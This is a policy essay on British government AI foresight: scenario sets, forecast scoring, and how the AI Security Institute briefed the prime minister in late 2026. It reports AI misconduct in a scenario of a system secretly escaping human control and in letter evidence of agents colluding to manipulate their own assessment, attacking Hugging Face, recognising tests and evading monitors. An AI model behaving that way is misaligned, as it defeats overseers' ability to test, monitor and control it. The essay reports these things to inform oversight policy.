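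| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches a system it calls human-level, and nobody can fully test it | A new model design keeps progress going | Progress continued, mostly through new training methods |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |

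The scenarios were most accurate about the problems governments would face. The Wild West scenario had cheap foreign models arriving in 2025, and DeepSeek's release matched this closely. In the Knife's Edge scenario, evaluators couldn't tell whether a model was behaving well only because it recognised a test. AISI was studying that problem by 2025, several years before the scenario's date.

Several other developments came early. GO-Science had expected highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s, after a breakthrough by open-source developers. By February 2026, closed models could complete some software tasks that take a person 12 hours. In AI Disappoints, the slowest scenario, only some organisations had even semi-autonomous agents by 2030, so its account of 2030 was already out of date in 2026.

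The biggest gap in the 2023 scenarios concerns the US government. They covered the power of technology companies and authoritarian states at length, but gave British officials little reason to prepare for the White House asking American companies to withhold models from AISI, as it did in September 2026.

In 2023, most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading companies, according to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025). AISI's 2026 estimate put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. This could count for or against the experts' view, because "catch up" came with no measure or date.

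Taken together, the scenarios have the same weakness. GO-Science said the real future would probably contain elements of all five. That is sensible, but it means DeepSeek can support one scenario and rapid progress another, while hardly anything counts against the set as a whole.

### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science published the new set on 15 June 2026, after working on it with AISI and DSIT. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops. The 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

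The officials kept most of the 2023 uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A low score for distribution means a few companies or countries control the best systems.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
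|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI has less effect than people expected. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but open-weight models nearly match closed ones, which spreads both the benefits and the attacks. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms. Transformation Economy has equally capable AI, but companies use it to replace staff, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system secretly works to escape human control.

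Augmented Growth is a new scenario that adds a more hopeful option to the set. GO-Science also raised the bottom of the capability scale, so a score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026, implicitly acknowledging that the old slow scenario underestimated progress.

Even so, readers could begin comparing the new scenarios with real events within months. In Take-Off, which describes the world from 2029, the US government gets the best models first and gives its closest intelligence allies limited access several months later. The White House asked for something similar but milder three months after publication.

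The slow scenarios may also be too slow again. In both, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859.

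### Testing a policy against them

Besides stress-testing, GO-Science recommends backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. It also recommends adding a shock, such as the leading companies suddenly falling behind, to see which plans would still work.

Policymakers can use scenarios to stress-test Britain's reliance on voluntary access to unreleased models. Voluntary access would probably work in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. In Open Frontier it would matter less, since AISI could download many of the most dangerous models itself. In Transformation Economy, two American companies would control most of the market, and access could depend on Britain's relations with Washington. In Take-Off, AISI would probably wait months for access. The test suggests keeping the agreements but also funding work that helps in every scenario,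 such as testing open-weight models and protecting hospitals from attack.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, technology companies and others about what each scenario would mean for patients, staff and care services, and used the answers to revise the scenarios.

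The department reasonably set aside the two slow scenarios to focus on the hardest problems, but a hospital system that invests heavily in AI could lose a lot of money in one of them, Slow Burn. The department had to make that choice without likelihood estimates, which were outside the scope of GO-Science's report.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines it, the score for one forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

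Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does reporting 50%.

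A minister can't always take a forecaster's probabilities at face value, even if the forecaster has a good score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains that a forecaster can be good at separating likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident. If events given a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, a department that weighs those probabilities against costs will spend too much preparing for some of them. A unit should also check its calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen. Scores are only comparable when forecasters answer the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

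### How well people have predicted AI

The largest test so far began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

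| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both are far worse than always forecasting 50%. But four questions is a small sample, and anyone who underestimated AI in general would have got all four wrong.

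The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either. A unit should therefore score its experts against a trend line, and use them mainly where they have a specific reason to expect the trend to change.

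*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that found similar errors. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. General forecasting skill may not be enough in a field that changes this quickly.

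The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart. Over that time, both experts and superforecasters became more inclined to rank AI's eventual impact with that of agriculture, though experts still thought an impact like electricity's was most likely.

The Riemann proof shows how much the wording of a question matters. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). On a plain reading, the event happened about 14 months after the survey. The forecast would get a respectable Brier score of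 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the event came.

*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was stricter. It required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the question may stay open despite the proof. A minister who saw only the two dates could easily think the groups disagreed about AI, when they had partly answered different questions.

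AI systems can make forecasts too. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from a 2024 study in which superforecasters got 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best AI model working without human forecasts 0.136 (lower is better). Those models are now old, but ten professional forecasters still beat the best AI forecasters on 99 questions in a spring 2026 contest, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

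Some studies have found that AI already matches superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions these findings because many of the studies tested models on past events, and information about the outcome can leak into such tests. The choice of average can also mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 with 0.0225 for human experts, where lower is better. But the human figure is a median, and the experts' mean was 0.1573. The experts were usually very accurate but sometimes badly wrong, and a government would remember those errors.

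Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining people with AI. Good Judgment is a forecasting company, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the combination makes sense for a small unit. AI could update hundreds of minor forecasts every week while people work on the ten or so that might change a decision.

### The dispute over probabilities

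Scenario writers object that a probability can look more precise than the evidence behind it. A minister who hears that one future has a 60% chance may plan for that future and ignore the rest. GO-Science also distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data won't resolve it. A forecast also covers only the question somebody thought to ask. A story about how governments, companies and criminals might react to each other can reveal a problem nobody had considered.

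Forecasters argue that a scenario without a probability can't be proved wrong. We know that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and by how much, only because they gave numbers. An official who wrote in 2022 that rapid progress was "plausible" could claim to have been right whatever happened.

Forecasters also say that a government can't use scenarios to decide where to spend. Suppose a minister has £10 million, enough for only one of two proposals. Better protection for hospital computers would save £40 million in Open Frontier, while a reserve of emergency specialists would save £100 million in Take-Off. Neither would save anything in any other scenario. The reserve is the better choice if Take-Off is more than 40% as likely as Open Frontier, so the minister needs a view on that ratio but not exact probabilities.

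This example also weakens the complaint about false precision, since a rough range is often enough. If every expert thinks Take-Off is at least half as likely as Open Frontier, their disagreement about the exact figure doesn't change the decision. If their estimates fall on both sides of 40%, the minister learns that the choice is close.

Scenario writers' best argument for leaving out probabilities is that scenarios are meant to prepare people and expose weak policies rather than predict events. They can be useful even if the events never happen, just as a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. This justifies writing scenarios without probabilities, but budget decisions still need them.

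### Using both

Giving each full scenario a probability doesn't work well. If a scenario has six independent elements, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all six come true is under 2%. GO-Science's scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. It would be easier to put probabilities on the three levels of capability behind the scenarios, because progress by 2030 will have slowed, continued or accelerated.

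A unit can also forecast the early signs of each scenario. For Open Frontier, it might ask whether AISI will estimate before the end of 2027 that open-weight models are less than three months behind on cyber tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding regular contests to forecast milestones six to 24 months away, and giving more weight to the forecasts of people who do well. Officials would then learn which forecasters to trust while there was still time to use their advice.

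Forecasts can also depend on a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated dangers such as losses from cybercrime, often under a specified pace of AI progress. Suppose experts put the chance of a major cyber disaster at 10% if progress slows, 20% if it continues and 50% if it accelerates. A unit that gives those three paths probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% gets an overall chance of 2 + 12 + 10 = 24%. A minister who expects faster progress might give them 10%, 50% and 40%, which makes 31%. Both use the same estimates of the danger on each path, so their totals differ only because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

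The questions need careful wording. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This gives a vague scenario a definite test. But AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported the answer for rapid progress, which was a share of the panel, as a probability ("23% odds"). Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" would give "rapid" almost no chance of winning the vote.

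Forecasts can also show when scenarios need rewriting. GO-Science took more than two years to replace its first set of scenarios, while a unit can update a list of 20 forecasts every month. If the forecast chance of a development happening before 2030 rises above, say, 80%, officials should stop using any scenario that assumes it won't.

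## Briefing political leaders and parliaments

A foresight unit can test models well and still change nothing if the prime minister hears the results too late or hears a stronger claim than the evidence supports. AISI's letter of 29 November 2026 reached Andy Burnham in time for him to read parts of it to MPs the next day. But by that evening, the press had credited AISI with a striking line that was Burnham's.

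### Ways to reach a leader

| Channel | What it suits | Who can block or soften it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser in the leader's office | Quick questions and explaining a result before a meeting | The adviser, and the staff who control the leader's diary |
| Regular note | Trends and small changes | Officials who summarise it for the leader |
| Cabinet committee | Decisions that involve several departments | The officials who set the agenda, and departments that comment on drafts |
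| Urgent letter | A finding that can't wait or needs a written record | Senior officials who see the draft, and the leader, who decides who else reads it |
| Live demonstration | An ability that is hard to picture | Whoever chooses what to show |
| Intelligence briefing | Secrets about foreign programmes or attackers | The agencies that own the sources |

An adviser is usually the fastest channel to a leader, and the only one that can answer follow-up questions at any time of day. When Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, she could explain a test result and say how much she trusted it. An adviser also chooses what to leave out, and nobody else may notice.

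Regular notes are useful partly because they are repetitive. If the same few measurements arrive every month in the same order, a leader can see what has changed without relearning the subject. The routine also makes an urgent letter more effective, because the leader can tell that it differs from the usual notes.

Even a prime minister who accepts the unit's advice needs other ministers to spend money and change plans, so big decisions usually go to a cabinet committee. Departments comment on the committee's papers first, and a sentence that embarrasses one of them may be removed. The unit could attach its own page, which departments could answer but not edit.

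A minister will probably remember a demonstration of a model breaking into a simulated company network longer than a percentage. But one successful run doesn't show whether the model succeeds every time or once in ten attempts, so the presenter should give the success rate first and also show a failed run.

Intelligence briefings, unlike demonstrations, can include the best information about a hostile government's plans, but the leader can't repeat it to the hospital managers who would have to act on it.

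### What a good brief contains

A good brief gives a leader the unit's finding, how sure the unit is, the evidence, why the finding matters, what the choices are and when the unit will look again. A brief on AISI's December result on its hardest cyber test, for example, would fit on one page. The choices and review date in this example are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts |
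| Confidence | High for this network; low for real networks with a security team watching |
| Evidence | AISI's own tests of 10–13 November, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off |
| Consequences | If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could have a similar ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027 |
| Choices | Warn operators of critical services now; first run a test with live defenders, which takes six weeks; or wait for the next open-weight model |
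| Next review | 31 January 2027, or sooner if an open-weight model gets into the network |

A unit's confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. It might put the chance of a serious attack at 60% after years of good data, or after one week and two conflicting tests. The second estimate could easily be 30% a month later, so a leader might reasonably respond to it with steps that are easy to reverse.

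Officials often leave policy options out of their briefings because they don't want to make policy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished advisers who argue for one policy from those who set out the range of options. A testing body can set out options without arguing for one. If it offers none, the minister will still ask what to do and will get an answer from whoever is in the room.

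### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page briefing on a Sunday. On Monday he read out two passages from it to the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees and questions the prime minister a few times a year. He promised to publish the rest that afternoon.

The letter drew on company figures as well as AISI's own tests. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises much of this evidence:

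- OpenAI said that each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.
- About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them.
- GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
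- When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.
- In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own assessment. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

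Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the letter also covered the falling doubling time for cyber tasks.

Most of these findings concern control rather than speed. The monitoring failures are probably the most useful for a minister, because companies plan to rely on AI to check AI, and the 51% figure suggests that giving the checker more information can make it perform worse. The 50 records out of 100,000 are harder to interpret. Fifty might be enough if nearly all the flags were trivial and staff picked the worst cases, but a random selection could easily have missed a serious one.

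### Fact, belief and unknown

The two passages that Burnham read, which Byrne published in a transcript, mix several kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What Burnham could have asked next |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities "are advancing rapidly" | Fact | Which ones, and how fast? |
| Companies "are now using AI to build their next models" | Fact | For how much of the work? |
| There is "evidence that this is accelerating development" | Fact about the evidence, with no size given | By how much, and who measured it? |
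| How far this will go, and whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement | Unknown | What would we see first? |
| Capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | Belief, which the directors call "highly uncertain" | How likely is that, and by when? |
| This could have "potentially significant consequences for harm" | Possibility | What harm, and to whom? |

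The sentence about control contains five qualifications: "believe", "highly uncertain", "on the current course", "could" and "potentially". Each is reasonable, but together they let a reader assume almost any probability. One minister might take the sentence to mean a 5% chance and another 60%, and both could leave the meeting believing they agreed.

Intelligence services have long known about this problem. Sherman Kent, a senior American analyst, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his team had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had approved those words what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence assessments now use a standard scale that omits "could" and defines "likely" as 55–75% and "a realistic possibility" as 40–50%.

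AISI's directors might have written, for example: "We think it is likely (55–75%) that by the end of 2027 at least one company will be unable to review most of its AI agents' research. Our confidence is low because most of the evidence comes from the companies." Burnham could have disagreed with that estimate, asked what would change it, and checked it a year later.

There are good reasons to avoid giving a number, since it would have become the headline and AISI's staff may not have agreed on one. Turing Post criticised a probability that spread widely online, a greater than 10% chance of human extinction, because it came without an explanation of how anyone had reached it or what evidence would change it. That criticism is a reason to explain a number rather than omit it, and a range gives critics less false precision to attack.

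The message sounded more certain as it spread. After the first passage, Burnham added in his own words that self-improvement without people appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". That evening, a Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed that phrase to AISI's letter. The government's press release quoted Burnham saying the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham had read the caveats aloud, but a reader who saw only the coverage could have thought AISI was much surer than it was.

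AISI could have reduced the risk by giving the prime minister one sentence to use in public with the uncertainty built into it, because a caveat in a separate clause is the first thing a newspaper cuts.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important claim on 30 November was that AI is accelerating its own development. Public evidence supports this for some companies, but estimates of the size of the effect vary widely.

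GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. At OpenAI, agents' daily running time had reached 3.1 times the human researchers' working hours by mid-August, according to *RSI走向真实研发*, in which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarizes a brokerage report. If the nearly six days in AISI's letter is a comparable measure, that ratio almost doubled again within a few months.

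These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they are progressing. An agent that spends six hours on a bad idea still adds six hours to the total. People also still make many of the decisions. An OpenAI employee has said that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, but that AI systems run the experiments under human direction (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

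How a company reports its results also matters. According to ai-monitor's summary, agents completed almost half of OpenAI's multi-hour research tasks without human help. 华尔街见闻 reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the completed tasks lasting four to eight hours. Both could describe the same result, but the 华尔街见闻 figure counts only completed tasks. If agents completed 60% of the tasks they tried, and needed no help with 45% of the completed ones, they would have finished only 27% of all their tasks alone.

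METR's November assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase, it raised the pace by about 60% in the central case and by 18% at the bottom of the range. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

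Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own work had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment.

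AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day project to develop a model, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast. If people spend some of the saved time checking the code, the gain is smaller.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious in an interview that came out on 29 November, the date of AISI's letter. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, whereas AISI uses the term for a process with no human involvement. The company's work may also have changed in the weeks between the October report and the interview.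 The report deserves more weight because it included measurements, and executives can use interviews to impress customers and investors.

AISI published its own explanation, *Technical primer*, on the day Burnham spoke. The primer notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Experts disagreed about how far automation could go at a July 2025 workshop, the basis of CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026). The evidence since then has mostly settled whether AI helps, but not where that help will stop, so AISI's wording in the letter holds up well. Burnham's "a lot closer" is a fair reading of the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of Google DeepMind's October report.

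### What the letter changed

Several announcements followed on 30 November, many of them in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The dates suggest that most of this work began before the letter arrived.

| Action | When it began | Likely link to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027 | Burnham's pledge in September | None |
| Talks with company heads | Calls to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, with Sam Altman of OpenAI to follow | None for the first two |
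| Four principles for AI | Announced on 30 November, two weeks after a committee report with similar ideas | The letter supported them but probably didn't produce them |
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | Announced on 30 November | Unclear, but officials had probably planned it already |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 to agree | Announced on 30 November | A more definite form of the September pledge |
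| Draft international standards from AISI before the G20 meets in Miami | Announced on 30 November | Possibly grew out of AISI's advice |
| Review of all departments' cyber defences | After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November | None; the attack prompted it |

The four principles are that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies. That is the most specific of these ideas and the one that most needs the companies' agreement, since ministers have resisted a law requiring independent tests.

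The press release went online at 3.14 pm and the letter ten minutes later. A government can't design a cabinet committee and an international agreement overnight, so Burnham's team must have known roughly what AISI would write. He told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and the press release mentioned several days of conversations with AISI and company leaders.

The letter probably had little effect by itself, though it gave Burnham an official finding that he could quote and other people could read, and it may have settled the timing. AISI could still have had more influence than this suggests, if its staff had already persuaded him privately over the previous weeks.

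### Overdue, alarmist or too vague

Campaigners had wanted more than this for months. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to call on governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI and called for immediate limits. An opinion piece in PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, went further. Anyone who held these views in September would find a "highly uncertain" warning in late November overdue and a year of G20 talks slow. Burnham himself accepted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

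The letter also alarmed people outside Britain. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, told Danish readers that it was ominous and had raised eyebrows around the world. ai-monitor saw no reason to panic, but thought the letter ended the comfortable belief that people had AI development under control.

In September, before the letter appeared, Moody (2026) objected in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that talk of agents "going rogue" treats software like a person and obscures other important issues, though Moody took the incidents themselves seriously. The passages Burnham read mostly avoid this fault, because they concern what AI can do and how well people can oversee it. Burnham's own phrase about systems that "could build themselves" comes closer to the language Moody criticises.

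A fairer criticism is that the two passages are vague. They give no date, no probability and no sign of what would make AISI more or less worried, so an energy minister who heard them wouldn't have known what to do next. In AISI's defence, Burnham needed a reason to change the government's direction more than he needed a list of tasks, and AISI advises on risk rather than making policy. But a change of direction needs other governments too. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 only if the US and China take part. An American or Chinese official would want firmer claims than statements about what "could" happen.

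### Secret or published advice

Private advice lets an official be blunt. A prime minister can ask a basic question without embarrassment, and the unit can describe an unreleased model or a weakness in the power grid. Companies will also share more with the unit if they trust it to keep the information confidential.

Publishing advice lets organisations such as hospitals and banks prepare, and lets outside researchers find mistakes. When the UK government published AISI's first trends report in 2025, the reasons given in its factsheet included transparency, public understanding and cutting through "hype and misinformation". Publication also makes advice harder to ignore. During the Covid pandemic in 2020, the British government started releasing its scientific advisers' papers after criticism of their secrecy, and journalists could then compare the advice with the government's decisions.

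Some exchanges are public on both sides, so readers can see whether the question was answered. Three ministers wrote to the Bank of England about AI in financial services on 28 January 2026, and Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on 1 April in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. Nine weeks is fine for a considered answer about regulation, but too slow for one about a new cyber capability.

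Caveats can be lost when an assessment is made public. In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that the government's public dossier hadn't made clear enough how limited the evidence was. The limits were clearer in the secret assessments. A public version should therefore keep the same findings and confidence levels as the private one, even if it leaves out some details.

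In November, Burnham decided to make AISI's letter public. The letter supported what he wanted to announce, so his decision shows little about whether he would have published one that didn't. If leaders choose case by case, the public will mostly see the advice that suited them. AISI also risks looking like part of the government's campaign when its findings appear alongside a political launch. In October, Taylor (2026) described AISI in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew. Publishing a short letter every quarter, whatever it contains, would make each one less of a political event.

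### Briefing parliaments

Parliaments need their own advice because they vote on laws and check whether ministers acted on warnings, but that advice often arrives late. MPs had read in the Financial Times about the model that Anthropic withheld from AISI, and in September 2026 they asked Burnham about it. According to AJ Bell, their questions also followed a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI poses a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

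The AI minister's written statement of 7 September, which included AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks, gave Parliament more solid information. A written statement reaches every member at once and stays on the record, but members cannot question the minister when it arrives. MPs who wanted to know the basis for the figure, or which services were at risk, had to ask another way.

On the same day, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete asking for urgent arrangements to meet AISI. It had first asked in July, but its request "went unconfirmed until this week". The delay may have occurred because the government broke up AISI's department in July and the institute changed directors in August, but those were also the weeks when MPs most needed to know who was responsible for what. The committee questioned AISI at its hearing on 13 October, about three months after the first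 request.

A minister's promise is not enough to prevent this. As technology secretary, Kyle told Parliament in writing that he would keep both Houses updated on AISI's work, but by September 2026 he had left that post and his former department no longer existed.

The Liaison Committee's session on 30 November allowed real questions. Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment. Burnham replied that some of them had asked for government intervention because they were worried themselves, which didn't fully answer the question. The MPs had heard two passages but hadn't read the other pages, so they couldn't ask about the 50 records out of 100,000, for example. Burnham followed up that evening with the two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026), after the session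 had ended. Giving the chair a confidential copy that morning would have done no harm.

American legislators have a harder time, since CAISSI has published few of its findings. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the White House task force, asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. A testing centre could then send its findings to one committee instead of a dozen that each cover part of the subject.

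A legislature also needs staff who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. The UK Parliament has had its own science and technology office since 1989, but the office has no access to unreleased models. Within ten working days, AISI could send the relevant committees the same one-page notes that go to the prime minister, with secret material removed. It could also hold a private technical session before each public hearing, so that MPs don't spend the hearing on basic questions such as what an AI agent is.

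### How briefing fails

The most common weakness is dependence on one person. AISI exists largely because Rishi Sunak cared about the subject. The UK government's advice on his later post as a senior adviser to Anthropic calls him the "driving force" behind the 2023 summit. Burnham is interested too, but he found it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since July, which suggests it wasn't a priority when he took office. A successor might have little interest in it. A fixed quarterly meeting would survive a change of leader better than a personal friendship, because it would continue unless the next prime minister cancelled it.

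Relying on one adviser can be just as risky. In 1942 Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, overestimated how many German homes British bombers could destroy. C. P. Snow recounts in *Science and Government* (1961) that two other scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought the figure five or six times too high. A survey after the war found it was ten times too high. Neither critic had Lindemann's access to Churchill. A prime minister's AI adviser should therefore sometimes bring someone who disagrees to meetings, and AISI's directors should be able to ask to meet the prime minister without going through the adviser.

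Leaders pay less attention to warnings when they get too many. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its forces against an Egyptian attack that never came. That October, officials discounted similar signs until just before Egypt and Syria attacked. Historians disagree about how much the earlier alarm contributed. AI makes this problem worse because almost every new model breaks some record. If a unit sends an urgent letter each time, leaders will soon stop reading them.

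A unit that gives useful warnings will also raise some false alarms. Suppose extra protection costs hospitals £2 million and would prevent £40 million of damage if an attack came. The protection is worth buying whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. If the unit warns at 10%, about nine in ten warnings will be followed by no attack, even if its estimates are perfect. A leader who hears this in advance is less likely to conclude after three quiet months that the testers don't know what they are doing. Not every warning needs to go to the prime minister. In April 2026, for example, ministers wrote directly to businesses about cyberattacks (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

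Companies also brief leaders directly. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis before the date on AISI's letter, and asked both what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do. A prime minister should have these conversations, because both men know things that AISI doesn't. But a chief executive can give a sincere warning and still favour rules that suit the company. Burnham treated the companies' worry as evidence that the danger was real, although Anthropic had just removed much of the detail that would have let outsiders check. An official from the testing unit could prepare questions, join the call and then record which claims can be verified.

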